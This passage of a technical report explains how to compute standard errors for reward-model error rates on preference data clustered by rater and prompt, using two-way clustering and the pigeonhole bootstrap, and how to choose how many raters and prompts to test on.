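- The 39,000 pairs with a common rater have a covariance of 0.006. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, which adds 468.
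- The 4,000 pairs with a common prompt have a covariance of 0.024 and also count twice, which adds 192.

The total is 1,080. Dividing by 2,000² gives a variance of 0.00027 and a standard error of 0.0164, or 1.64 percentage points.

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, derives a general formula for any pattern of raters and prompts. Let n_i be the number of comparisons by rater i and m_j the number on prompt j. Averaging the random-effects model over all the comparisons gives

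ē − μ = (1/N) (Σ_i n_i a_i + Σ_j m_j b_j + Σ_ij ε_ij),

where ē is the measured error rate. The terms on the right are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(ē) = (1/N²) (σ_a² Σ_i n_i² + σ_b² Σ_j m_j² + N σ_ε²).

Now define ν_A = Σ_i n_i² / N and ν_B = Σ_j m_j² / N. The variance becomes

Var(ē) = (ν_A σ_a² + ν_B σ_b² + σ_ε²) / N.

ν_A is the average number of comparisons that have the same rater as a randomly chosen comparison, including the chosen one. ν_B is the same average for prompts. In the running example, ν_A is 40 and ν_B is 5, so the variance is (0.24 + 0.12 + 0.18) / 2,000 = 0.00027, as before.

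Raters account for 44 per cent of this variance, prompts for 22 per cent and the remainder for 33 per cent. Raters account for more than prompts, even though the variance component for prompts is four times as large, because a rater's deviation from the mean affects 40 comparisons and a prompt's affects only five.

When some raters make more comparisons than others, ν_A is larger than the average number of comparisons per rater. In the earlier example of four raters with 50 comparisons and one with 300, the average is 100, but ν_A is (4 × 50² + 300²) / 500 = 200. Owen gives a larger example, Netflix's published dataset of about 100 million film ratings. The average customer rated 209 films and the average film had 5,654 ratings, but ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

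### What the naive standard error leaves out

The naive bootstrap resamples single comparisons. Owen shows that its variance is on average close to

(σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ε²) / N,

which is the correct formula with ν_A and ν_B both replaced by 1. In the running example this gives 0.21 / 2,000 and a standard error of 1.02 points.

The naive 95 per cent interval around an error rate of 30 per cent runs from 28.0 to 32.0 per cent. The correct one runs from 26.8 to 33.2, because the 2,000 comparisons are only as informative as about 780 independent ones. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with new raters and prompts, only about 78 per cent of the naive intervals would contain the true error rate. Drawing more bootstrap samples wouldn't help, because each sample treats the comparisons as independent.

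### One-way clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error allows for correlation within groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models in which questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
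|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about passages | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H, questions about passages | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM, maths problems in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Miller therefore suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. An evaluation framework that computes a standard error from individual questions, or bootstraps them, also ignores the clustering unless the user specifies the clusters.

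To cluster by rater, the analyst counts each rater's errors, subtracts the number expected at the overall error rate, squares the difference, adds the squares and divides by N². In the running example, a rater with 40 comparisons should make the reward model wrong 12 times. A rater with 18 errors is 6 above that and adds 36 to the sum, and a rater with exactly 12 adds nothing. In symbols,

V_R = (1/N²) Σ_i (Σ_j (e_ij − ē))²,

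where the inner sum covers the prompts that rater i judged. Clustering by prompt gives V_P, with the same calculation done for each prompt. The naive variance V_N squares each comparison's deviation separately.

On average, V_R is about (ν_A σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ε²) / N, which includes the correlation between comparisons by the same rater but treats different raters' comparisons on the same prompt as independent. It gives a standard error of 1.49 points. V_P includes the correlation within prompts but omits the correlation between a rater's comparisons on different prompts, and gives a standard error of 1.24 points. Miller's tests have a fixed answer key and no raters, so clustering in one way is enough. A reward model's test set usually has clusters by both rater and prompt, and clustering by prompt alone would leave out the variance from raters, which is the larger source in the running example.

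There are three cases in which one-way clustering is right for preference data:

- In a nested design such as PRISM's, any two comparisons with a common prompt also have a common rater. Clustering by rater therefore includes both correlations.
- If the target is the error for new raters on these 400 prompts only, the prompts are not a sample. The true standard error is then √((0.24 + 0.18) / 2,000), or 1.45 points, and clustering by rater gives 1.49.
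- If the target is the error for these 50 raters on new prompts, the true standard error is √((0.12 + 0.18) / 2,000), or 1.22 points, and clustering by prompt gives 1.24.

### Two-way clustered standard errors

For new raters and new prompts, the analyst combines the three variances:

V_two-way = V_R + V_P − V_N.

V_R contains each comparison paired with itself and all pairs with a common rater. V_P contains each comparison paired with itself and all pairs with a common prompt. Adding them counts the self-pairs twice, so the formula subtracts them once. In squared percentage points, the running example gives

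2.22 + 1.53 − 1.05 = 2.70,

and the square root is 1.64 points, the true value.

Economists have used this formula routinely since Cameron and colleagues proposed it in 2011. It doesn't require estimates of the variance components, though these matter later for choosing the size of a test set. It also allows some raters to be more variable than others. Owen warns that using a single variance component for all raters instead, estimated with equal weight for each, will underestimate the variance if the busiest raters are also the most variable.

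If one rater supplies several comparisons on one prompt, as in a ranking of nine responses, the analyst should subtract the variance clustered by rater-prompt combination instead of V_N, because V_R and V_P both include every pair from that ranking.

The same formulas work for log loss, with each comparison's loss in place of e_ij. They also work for weighted averages if each deviation is multiplied by its comparison's weight. When raters are weighted equally, each comparison by rater i has weight 1 / (number of raters × n_i) instead of 1/N.

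### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap is useful for quantities with no simple variance formula, such as the median error rate across raters. The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples raters and prompts instead of comparisons. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 raters at random with replacement from the 50 in the test set, and record how many times each one was drawn.
2. Separately, draw 400 prompts with replacement from the 400, and record the same counts.
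3. Give each comparison a weight equal to its rater's count times its prompt's count. A comparison has a weight of zero if its rater or its prompt was not drawn.
4. Calculate the weighted error rate, which is the total weight of the wrong predictions divided by the total weight of all comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 at least 1,000 times. Take the standard error and the interval from the standard deviation and percentiles of the results, as in the naive bootstrap.

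Step 4 must divide by the total weight because that total varies between draws. The procedure takes seconds because it requires no new predictions from the reward model.

Owen used ten such samples to check a small pattern in the Netflix data. Customers' average rating was about 0.02 higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays. The average difference across the resamples was about eight times its standard deviation, so the pattern was very unlikely to be due to which customers and films happened to be in the data. An analyst could use the same method to check whether a reward model is really worse on coding prompts than on travel prompts.

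For an error rate, the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance. Its average is approximately

((ν_A + 2) σ_a² + (ν_B + 2) σ_b² + 3 σ_ε²) / N.

In the running example, the approximate variance is (0.252 + 0.168 + 0.54) / 2,000, so the standard error is 2.19 points. Owen's full formula includes small terms that the approximation leaves out, such as one divided by the number of raters, and gives 2.17 points.

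The remainder counts three times because of how much the weights vary. In a naive bootstrap, the number of times a comparison appears has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. In a pigeonhole bootstrap it is the product of two independent counts of that kind. The mean of the squared product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the variance is 4 − 1² = 3. The tripling also follows from another way to write the pigeonhole variance, which is approximately

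V_R + V_P + V_N.

Each of these three variances includes the remainder once. The two-way formula subtracts V_N where the pigeonhole bootstrap adds it.

| Method | Variance, squared points | Standard error, points | Share of 95 per cent intervals containing the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.05 | 1.02 | 78% |
| Clustered by prompt | 1.53 | 1.24 | 86% |
| Clustered by rater | 2.22 | 1.49 | 92% |
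| Two-way clustered | 2.70 | 1.64 | 95% |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 4.80 | 2.19 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the error rate is normally distributed and that each standard error equals its average value.

### When the excess matters

Owen calls the pigeonhole bootstrap mildly conservative, which is accurate for the large datasets that motivated the method. If the Netflix data had the running example's variance components, the extra terms would raise the variance by 0.03 per cent, but in the running example they raise it by 78 per cent.

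The excess is always about twice the naive variance. If D is the true variance divided by the naive variance, the pigeonhole standard error is therefore too large by a factor of

√(1 + 2/D).

The factor is 1.33 in the running example, where D is 2.6, and 1.10 when D is 10. Preference data tend to have a low D for two reasons. First, a single choice between two responses is hard to predict even for someone who knows the rater and the prompt, so the remainder makes up most of the variance of a zero-or-one error. Second, most prompts have only a few comparisons, which keeps ν_B small.

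Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the factor. If the developer doubles the number of raters and prompts while keeping 40 comparisons per rater and five per prompt, every variance in the table halves and D stays at 2.6. Owen's proof that the relative error disappears in large samples requires ν_A and ν_B to grow without limit, which doesn't happen when each new prompt gets five raters.

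### Why no bootstrap is exact

McCullagh, in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), proved that no resampling scheme of this general kind gives an unbiased variance for crossed data. The proof concerns the simplest case, a complete table in which every rater judges every prompt once. It has three steps:

1. Among formulas that are quadratic in the data and treat all raters alike and all prompts alike, exactly one is unbiased for the variance of the mean. Apart from small-sample corrections, it is the two-way clustered variance.
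2. For some tables, that formula gives a negative number.
3. A bootstrap variance is also quadratic in the data, provided that the random draws don't depend on the data. But it is the variance of a set of resampled means, so it can't be negative.

A bootstrap variance therefore can't equal the unbiased formula, and it must be biased.

A table with two raters and two prompts illustrates the conflict. Suppose the reward model is wrong about the first rater only on the first prompt, and wrong about the second rater only on the second prompt. Each rater and each prompt then has an error rate of 0.50, so neither raters nor prompts appear to differ. The unbiased formula gives a variance of −0.25, and the pigeonhole bootstrap gives 0.06. A true variance can't be negative, but the unbiased formula is right on average only because such estimates offset overestimates from other tables.

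The pigeonhole bootstrap gives the correct variance in the limit as the numbers of raters and prompts grow, if the table is complete and at least one of σ_a² and σ_b² is a fixed positive number. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2018) proves this for a wide range of statistics, and also proves that the two-way clustered variance is consistent. This doesn't contradict McCullagh's result, because that paper studies tables in which the share of filled combinations doesn't fall towards zero. In such tables ν_A and ν_B grow with the data, and the rater and prompt terms soon become much larger than the remainder. McCullagh points out that the bootstrap still fails if the rater and prompt components are so small that their contributions remain similar to the remainder's. The running example is such a case, with contributions of 0.24, 0.12 and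 0.18.

### Removing the excess

Since the excess is about twice the naive variance, the analyst can run both bootstraps and subtract. In the running example, 4.80 − 2 × 1.05 = 2.70, which again gives 1.64 points. Owen mentions this correction and warns that the result can be negative. The subtraction also brings little benefit for a plain error rate, because

(V_R + V_P + V_N) − 2V_N = V_R + V_P − V_N.

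The result is the two-way clustered variance, which the analyst could have calculated from a formula without resampling. The correction is more useful for statistics that have no such formula.

Subtracting variances doesn't narrow the bootstrap percentiles. The analyst can either build the interval from the corrected standard error or shrink each resampled value's distance from the original estimate, multiplying it by 1.64 / 2.19 = 0.75 in the running example. Owen suggests it may be better to accept a slightly wide histogram than to narrow it using the naive variance. That is sensible when D is large, but with a D of 2.6 the interval is a third too wide.

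### Random weights instead of resampling

*Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) replaces the counts in steps 1 and 2 with independent random weights with mean 1 and variance 1. Each rater and each prompt gets a weight, and a comparison's weight is the product of its rater's weight and its prompt's weight. Because the rater and prompt weights are independent, several computers can process parts of a large dataset without coordinating their draws. The bias is nearly the same as in the pigeonhole bootstrap.

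Poisson weights closely imitate ordinary resampling. Owen and Eckles also consider exponential weights and "double-or-nothing" weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each repetition with double-or-nothing weights uses a random half of the raters and a random half of the prompts, or about 500 of the 2,000 comparisons in the running example. Owen and Eckles calculated that, for the naive bootstrap, these weights give the most stable variance estimate for a given number of repetitions, though the differences were small. They are a poor choice with very few raters because all the raters' weights can be zero, which happens in about one repetition out of 32 with five raters. Exponential weights are always positive, so they avoid this problem.

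Random weights also work with more than two kinds of cluster, for example if the analyst treats the language models that wrote the responses as a third sample. The overestimate is then larger, because a remainder specific to one combination of rater, prompt and language model counts about seven times instead of three. With r kinds of cluster, the factor is 2^r − 1.

Owen and Eckles also give a crude upper bound, the naive variance multiplied by the largest ν, which needs no new resampling. In the running example, the bound is 40 × 1.05 = 42 squared points, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points, too large to be useful.

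For nested data, the analyst should resample only the outer clusters and keep all the data inside each cluster drawn. McCullagh compared six ways to bootstrap data with one kind of cluster. For the overall mean, resampling whole clusters gave a variance that was too low only by a factor of (b − 1)/b, where b is the number of clusters, which is a 2 per cent shortfall with 50 raters. Resampling both raters and the comparisons within each rater made the variance too large, and ignoring the raters made it too small. For PRISM, the analyst should draw participants and keep all of each drawn participant's conversations.

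### Few raters

A variance estimate based on few raters is both too low on average and very uncertain. Suppose five raters each judge all 400 prompts, which also gives 2,000 comparisons. Now ν_A is 400, and the true standard error is

√((2.4 + 0.12 + 0.18) / 2,000) = 3.67 points.

The naive standard error is still 1.02.

The clustered formula measures each rater's errors against the overall error rate, which those same five raters determine. This shrinks the deviations, so V_R contains on average only four fifths of the variance due to raters. Multiplying V_R by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of raters, corrects the average, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few raters. If the rater effects are roughly normal, a variance estimated from R raters has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/(R − 1)), which is 20 per cent for 50 raters and 71 per cent for five.

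To allow for this uncertainty, analysts usually replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 raters and 2.78 for five. In the example, the 95 per cent interval would typically extend about 10 points either side of the estimate, which accurately reflects how little five raters can show about a population.

Davezies and colleagues are more optimistic, because their simulations suggest that the pigeonhole bootstrap may work very well with as few as five clusters of each kind. This may be partly because the method usually overestimates the variance, which offsets the downward bias from having few clusters. An analyst with five raters can't count on that offset, since the two biases depend on different features of the data and need not cancel.

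### One dominant rater

A standard error can be badly wrong when one rater supplies most of the data, even if the test set has many other raters. In the example where one rater made 300 of the 500 comparisons, the true variance due to raters is σ_a² times the sum of the squared shares, or 0.40σ_a², and that rater accounts for nine tenths of it.

But this rater also largely determines the overall error rate, so the deviation from it looks small. If s_i is rater i's share of the comparisons, the average contribution of rater effects to V_R is

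σ_a² Σ_i s_i² (1 − 2s_i + Σ_k s_k²).

The dominant rater contributes 0.36 × 0.2σ_a² = 0.072σ_a² and the other four together contribute 0.048σ_a², for a total of 0.12σ_a². The clustered variance contains less than a third of the true variance due to raters. With five equal raters it would contain four fifths, and multiplying by R/(R − 1) would correct it. With unequal shares, the multiplier has to depend on the shares.

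Giving each rater equal weight reduces the true variance due to raters from 0.40σ_a² to 0.20σ_a² and makes the standard correction valid again. The rest of the variance increases somewhat, because the 50 comparisons from each of the other raters now have more weight. If the target requires equal weight for each comparison, the analyst should at least report the error rate with and without the dominant rater.

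A dominant prompt causes the same problem. This is most likely when a near-duplicate template appears under many identifiers, so the standard error should use the same groups of linked prompts as clusters that were used to split the data.

### Weak cluster effects and negative variances

If raters and prompts don't affect the error rate, the naive standard error of 1.02 points is correct. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives 1.77 because its variance is three times the correct value. The two-way clustered variance is right on average but may be too low or negative in a particular test set, since V_R and V_P can both fall below V_N by chance.

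In McCullagh's complete table, the conventional remedy is to set any negative variance component to zero. For test sets of any shape, an analogous formula is

V = V_N + max(0, V_R − V_N) + max(0, V_P − V_N).

This variance estimate is the largest of the naive, rater-clustered, prompt-clustered and two-way clustered estimates. Taking the largest is reasonable because, if the random-effects model is right, the naive, rater-clustered and prompt-clustered estimates are each, on average, no larger than the true variance. The result is biased slightly upward when the cluster effects are close to zero.

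Another option is to leave out the subtraction and use V_R + V_P, which is never negative. In the running example this gives 1.94 points, between the two-way and pigeonhole results. Davezies and colleagues also propose a variance estimator that is always positive, and report that it may do much better than the standard two-way formula with few clusters.

### Interactions between raters and prompts

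Rater and prompt effects can also be weak when their interaction is strong. Suppose raters differ in how much they like long answers, and the reward model's scores don't depend on length. On half of the prompts the model happens to favour the longer response, and on the other half the shorter one. Raters who like long answers then agree with it more often on the first half of the prompts, and raters who like short answers agree with it more often on the second half. The model's average error rate is the same for every rater and for every prompt, so σ_a² and σ_b² are zero. But if the sample includes too many raters who like long answers and too many prompts where the model favours the longer response, the measured error rate will be too low.

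The sampling error in this case is the product of two chance imbalances, one among raters and one among prompts. A product of two normal variables isn't normally distributed. It is close to zero more often than a normal variable, and also very large more often. Menzel proved in 2021 that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the table's mean in all such cases. A weak rater effect alongside the interaction can change the shape of the distribution and still be too small to detect, however large the table.

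Hounyo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data*, avoid the problem by estimating the same mean from only some of the comparisons. They pair each rater at random with a different prompt, so no two of the comparisons they use share a rater or a prompt. Those comparisons are therefore independent, and an ordinary standard error is valid. One such matching leaves out most of the data, so the method averages over several. The number of matchings has to stay small compared with the number of raters, or the average will have the same awkward distribution as the mean of the full table. When there are fewer raters than prompts, Hounyo and colleagues recommend using the cube root of the number of raters, rounded down.

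They compared this method with two-way clustering and with a bootstrap by Menzel that first tests for row and column effects. The results below are for nominal 95 per cent intervals on complete 100 by 100 tables, and each row of results is based on 10,000 simulated tables.

| Source of variation | Two-way clustered: coverage (length) | Menzel's bootstrap: coverage (length) | Random matching: coverage (length) |
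|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 94.2% (0.039) | 94.6% (0.039) | 95.7% (0.205) |
| Row and column effects | 95.0% (0.551) | 95.0% (0.553) | 95.0% (0.551) |
| Interaction only | 59.7% (0.030) | 95.9% (0.045) | 95.9% (0.203) |
| Interaction and a weak row effect | 72.8% (0.044) | 92.2% (0.050) | 95.7% (0.207) |

Two-way clustering performed very badly when the data contained an interaction, partly because it often gave a variance of zero or less, which Hounyo and colleagues counted as an interval of zero length. Using the naive variance as a minimum would prevent most of this problem, since even the naive interval contains the true mean about 93 per cent of the time in a large table with only an interaction. Random matching was accurate throughout, but its intervals were four to five times as long as those of Menzel's bootstrap unless row and column effects dominated. A developer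 would have to value the guarantee highly to accept intervals that long.

In *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, Hounyo and Lin (2026) sort all two-way clustered data into five cases by the strength of the cluster effects and the interaction. They prove that reliable inference is possible in four of them. The fifth combines moderate cluster effects with a substantial interaction, and data from it can be indistinguishable from data in one of the other four. The fifth case would be manageable if the analyst knew the true variance due to each kind of cluster.

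Their recommended method is a wild bootstrap, which changes signs at random instead of resampling. It estimates an effect for each rater, an effect for each prompt and a remainder for each comparison, then rescales the estimated effects and drops those that appear to be noise. In each repetition, it draws +1 or −1 for every rater and every prompt. It multiplies each effect by its own sign and each remainder by the product of its rater's and prompt's signs, which preserves the interaction between raters and prompts. The method can also allow for correlation between neighbouring clusters, such as prompts from the same week of news.

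These problems are much smaller in a sparse test set. Suppose prompts are assigned to raters at random and the whole remainder in the running example is a systematic interaction. Only the part that would persist in a complete table has the awkward distribution. Since the test set fills one in ten combinations, that part is a tenth of the variance due to the remainder, or about 3 per cent of the total variance of the error rate. Interactions matter more when a panel judges every prompt and neither raters nor prompts differ much in their average error rates. Random matching is best suited to this situation, because its theory assumes a complete table.

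### Choosing a method

For an error rate on crossed data, the two-way clustered standard error is the best default. The analyst should calculate V_N, V_R and V_P, apply the correction for few clusters, and use the formula whose result is never smaller than any of the three. The table covers the main exceptions. Comparing two reward models on the same test set requires standard errors for paired differences, which this report covers later.

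| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Each prompt belongs to one rater | Cluster by rater, or resample whole raters |
| New raters, but a fixed list of prompts | Cluster by rater |
| A fixed panel of raters, but new prompts | Cluster by prompt |
| Fewer than about 20 raters | Two-way clustering with a multiplier from the t distribution, and each rater's error rate listed separately |
| One rater with a large share of the comparisons | Equal weight for each rater, or results with and without that rater |
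| A statistic with no variance formula | Pigeonhole bootstrap or random weights, with the excess removed if D is below about 10 |
| A complete table with weak rater and prompt effects | Wild bootstrap, or random matching if a guarantee matters more than precision |

The limit of 20 raters is a rule of thumb. With 20 raters, the estimate of the variance due to raters still has a relative standard deviation of about a third.

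## Choosing how many raters and prompts to test on

An analyst who knows the three variance components can work out the standard error of a test set before collecting it. Analysts usually estimate these components from a pilot, a small first round of comparisons that the reward model did not train on. Psychologists have long planned exams and rating studies this way. In their generalisability theory, a first study estimates the variance components, and a calculation called the D-study then predicts the error of each possible design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to evaluations in which language models are the judges.

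### Variance components by the method of moments

Errors on two comparisons by the same rater have a covariance of σ_a², so the average product of their deviations from the overall error rate estimates σ_a². With the variances from the previous section, V_R − V_N is the sum of these products divided by N², and V_P − V_N is the same for prompts. Dividing each sum by its number of pairs gives

σ_a² ≈ N² (V_R − V_N) / (Σ_i n_i² − N)

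σ_b² ≈ N² (V_P − V_N) / (Σ_j m_j² − N)

σ_ε² ≈ ē(1 − ē) − σ_a² − σ_b².

In the running example, N² (V_R − V_N) is about 468 and the divisor is 50 × 40² − 2,000 = 78,000, so the estimate for raters is 0.006. The estimate for prompts is 192 / 8,000 = 0.024. Both are slightly too low because ē is calculated from the same data. In a balanced design, the shortfall equals the squared standard error, here 0.00027, so the analyst can add it back.

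The pilot must be crossed, because a nested one can't separate σ_b² from σ_ε².

Estimates of σ_a² are imprecise. With 50 raters making 40 comparisons each, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0022, compared with a true value of 0.006. With a pilot of 20 raters making 20 comparisons each, the standard deviation is 0.0053, and about one such pilot in nine would give a negative estimate. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the estimate is most precise when each rater makes about (σ_b² + σ_ε²) / σ_a² comparisons, or 34 in the running example. Even with 34 comparisons per rater, reducing the standard deviation to a third of σ_a² takes about 73 raters and 2,500 comparisons in total, more than the test set contains.

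A small pilot can still show which design is better. In Messing's simulations under standard assumptions, the D-study always identified the change that would most reduce the error. To avoid a test set that is too small, the analyst can repeat the calculation with a larger rater variance. Doubling σ_a² to 0.012 would raise the standard error in the running example from 1.64 to 1.97 points.

Without a pilot, analysts can start by guessing how much accuracy varies between raters. If they expect 95 per cent of raters to have accuracies between 55 and 85 per cent, the standard deviation is 0.30 / 3.92 = 0.077 and σ_a² is 0.006. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) give a similar conversion for radiologists, but prefer estimates from a pilot or similar earlier studies.

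### Logistic regression and its different scale

The moment formulas treat errors as sums of effects, which can imply impossible error rates. A rater effect of −0.15 and a prompt effect of −0.20 would together give an error rate of −0.05. A crossed mixed-effects logistic regression avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds:

ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = β + u_i + v_j.

P_ij is the probability that the reward model wrongly predicts rater i's choice on prompt j, and u_i and v_j are normally distributed random effects for raters and prompts. Standard software such as R's lme4 package fits this model, and the analyst can add predictors such as the prompt's subject.

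The variances of u_i and v_j are in squared log-odds, so they can't go directly into a formula for the standard error of an error rate. For data like the running example, they would be about 0.19 for raters and 0.72 for prompts, compared with 0.006 and 0.024 on the error-rate scale. To convert them, the analyst can simulate:

1. Draw several thousand rater effects and several thousand prompt effects from the fitted normal distributions.
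2. For each rater, average P over all the prompts. The variance of these averages is σ_a².
3. For each prompt, average P over all the raters. The variance of these averages is σ_b².
4. Average P over everything to get μ, and calculate σ_ε² as μ(1 − μ) − σ_a² − σ_b².

A common shortcut multiplies both variances by the square of the logistic curve's slope, P(1 − P). At an error rate of 0.30 the slope is 0.21, which gives 0.0084 and 0.032, each at least 30 per cent too large. The slope is lower for most other combinations of rater and prompt, and averages about 0.18. Using 0.18² instead gives nearly the right answers.

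Intraclass correlations have the same problem. Software often calculates them on the log-odds scale, using π²/3 (about 3.29) as the residual variance. This gives 0.045 for raters and 0.17 for prompts, while the correlations between the errors themselves are 0.029 and 0.114.

A linear mixed model fitted to the zeros and ones gives variance components on the error-rate scale. Messing used this approach and checked it with a logistic model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2 per cent of the variance in the linear model and 71.4 per cent in the logistic one. The wording of the instructions accounted for 2.7 per cent in the linear model and 6.1 per cent in the logistic one, so the choice of scale mattered more for the small component. The linear model or the moment formulas are enough for planning a test set.

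### How much raters really differ

The raters' measured accuracies vary more than their true accuracies, because each rater makes only a limited number of comparisons. With n comparisons per rater, the variance of the measured rates is approximately

σ_a² + (σ_b² + σ_ε²) / n.

In the running example, the measured variance is 0.006 + 0.204 / 40 = 0.0111, which gives a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The true standard deviation is 7.7 points, so nearly half of the measured variance is noise. Hillis and Schartz make the same distinction for radiologists, whose measured accuracies also depend on which patients they happened to see.

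If true accuracies are roughly normal, a new rater at the tenth percentile has an accuracy of

70 − 1.28 × 7.7 = 60 per cent.

The average of 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model predicts some people's choices, but the measured rates exaggerate the problem. Their tenth percentile would be 56.5 per cent, and the model would appear to do worse than a coin toss for about 3 per cent of raters, when the true share is about 0.5 per cent.

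Estimates for individual raters need a similar correction. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 18 of a rater's 40 comparisons, or 45 per cent. Since only 0.006 / 0.0111 = 54 per cent of the measured variance reflects real differences between raters, the best estimate moves this rater's error rate 46 per cent of the way back towards the mean, to about 38 per cent. Without this step, a list of the raters with the worst results will include some who were unlucky in their prompts.

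### Three ways to spend 2,000 comparisons

In a balanced design, every rater makes the same number of comparisons and every prompt receives the same number. With R raters, C prompts and N comparisons, the variance formula from the previous section simplifies to

Var(ē) = σ_a²/R + σ_b²/C + σ_ε²/N.

The table applies it to three test sets of the same size. The variances are in squared percentage points.

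| Design | Comparisons per rater | Comparisons per prompt | Variance from raters | Variance from prompts | Variance from remainder | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, 200 prompts | 200 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.85 |
| 50 raters, 400 prompts | 40 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.64 |
| 200 raters, 2,000 prompts | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.15 |

The number of comparisons affects only the last part of the variance. With 50 raters, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.006 / 50), or 1.10 points, however many prompts the developer adds. Increasing the test set tenfold to 4,000 prompts and 20,000 comparisons by the same 50 raters would reduce the standard error from 1.64 to 1.16 points. Spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 200 raters and 2,000 prompts would reduce it slightly more.

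The formula also gives the number of raters and comparisons needed for a chosen standard error. For a standard error of 1 point with one comparison per prompt, a developer needs 264 raters making 10 comparisons each (2,640 in total) or 111 raters making 40 each (4,440 in total). With 60 raters or fewer, a developer can't reach 1 point no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

Recruiting and training raters costs money, so the cheapest design rarely has one comparison per rater. If adding a rater costs as much as c comparisons, and each prompt gets one comparison, the best number of comparisons per rater is

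√(c (σ_b² + σ_ε²) / σ_a²).

With c = 20, this is about 26 comparisons per rater in the running example. The exact number matters little. Switching from 50 raters making 40 comparisons each to 65 raters making 26 each, for the same price, would lower the standard error only from 1.49 to 1.46 points.

New prompts are often nearly free because a developer can take them from a product's logs. If someone has to write them, say, and each costs as much as q comparisons, the best number of comparisons per prompt is about √(q σ_ε² / σ_b²), which is 2.7 when q = 1. The same calculation applies to any source of variance that an analyst can sample more widely. In Messing's study of a safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5 per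 cent, at 120 times the original cost.

### A bound that doesn't assume normality

The intervals so far assume that the error rate is approximately normal. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need this assumption. For one fixed model, m raters and n comparisons per rater, the gap between the sample loss and the generalisation loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

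(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 g m (W/n + B))].

The terms are:

- g = ln(2/δ), which grows as the analyst demands more certainty. For 95 per cent, δ is 0.05 and g is 3.69.
- W, the average variance of the loss within a rater. In the running example it is σ_b² + σ_ε² = 0.204.
- B, the variance between raters' average losses. In the running example it is σ_a² = 0.006.

The loss must lie between 0 and 1. An error rate always does, but log loss can exceed 1, so Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale it.

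The proof first averages each rater's n losses. These m averages are independent if the raters and their prompts are separate draws, and each has a variance of W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then limits the probability of a gap larger than ε to

2 exp(−mε² / (2(W/n + B) + 2ε/3)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

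More comparisons from the same raters can't reduce the bound to zero, because only W is divided by n. B and the two terms containing g alone remain, and the effect of those two terms depends only on the number of raters.

With 50 raters and 40 comparisons each, W/n + B is 0.0111 and the bound is

(3.69 + √(13.6 + 36.9)) / 150 = 0.072,

or 7.2 points either side of the estimate. The normal interval is 1.96 × 1.64 = 3.2 points. With unlimited comparisons from the same 50 raters, the bound would still be 6.3 points. With 200 raters and ten comparisons each, it would be 3.8.

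The bound is wide because it must hold for every possible distribution of the losses. Even if all raters had the same average loss and n were unlimited, the bound would be 4.9 points with 50 raters. The normal interval is more useful for reporting a result, but the bound leads to the same choice of design. For a fixed total of m × n comparisons, it is smallest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible.

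The bound doesn't account for shared prompts, because its proof holds only if the raters' averages are independent. This matters little in the running example, where shared prompts raise the true variance from 2.2 to 2.7 squared points and the bound is loose enough to cover the increase. But the bound can be far too small when there are few prompts. Suppose 2,000 raters make one comparison each, but on only 20 prompts in total. The formula gives 2.8 points. The actual standard error is 3.6 points, almost all of it due to the choice of prompts, so a 95 per cent interval must extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

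### More ratings per prompt or more prompts

Researchers disagree about whether to collect several ratings per item or to rate more items once each. An item is whatever the raters judge, such as a prompt with its responses or a translated document.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) favours one rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, from English into German and Chinese. Three translators judged each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often a second study would agree with the first on the direction of every significant difference between translation systems. For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were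 consistently more stable than those with two ratings on half as many documents.

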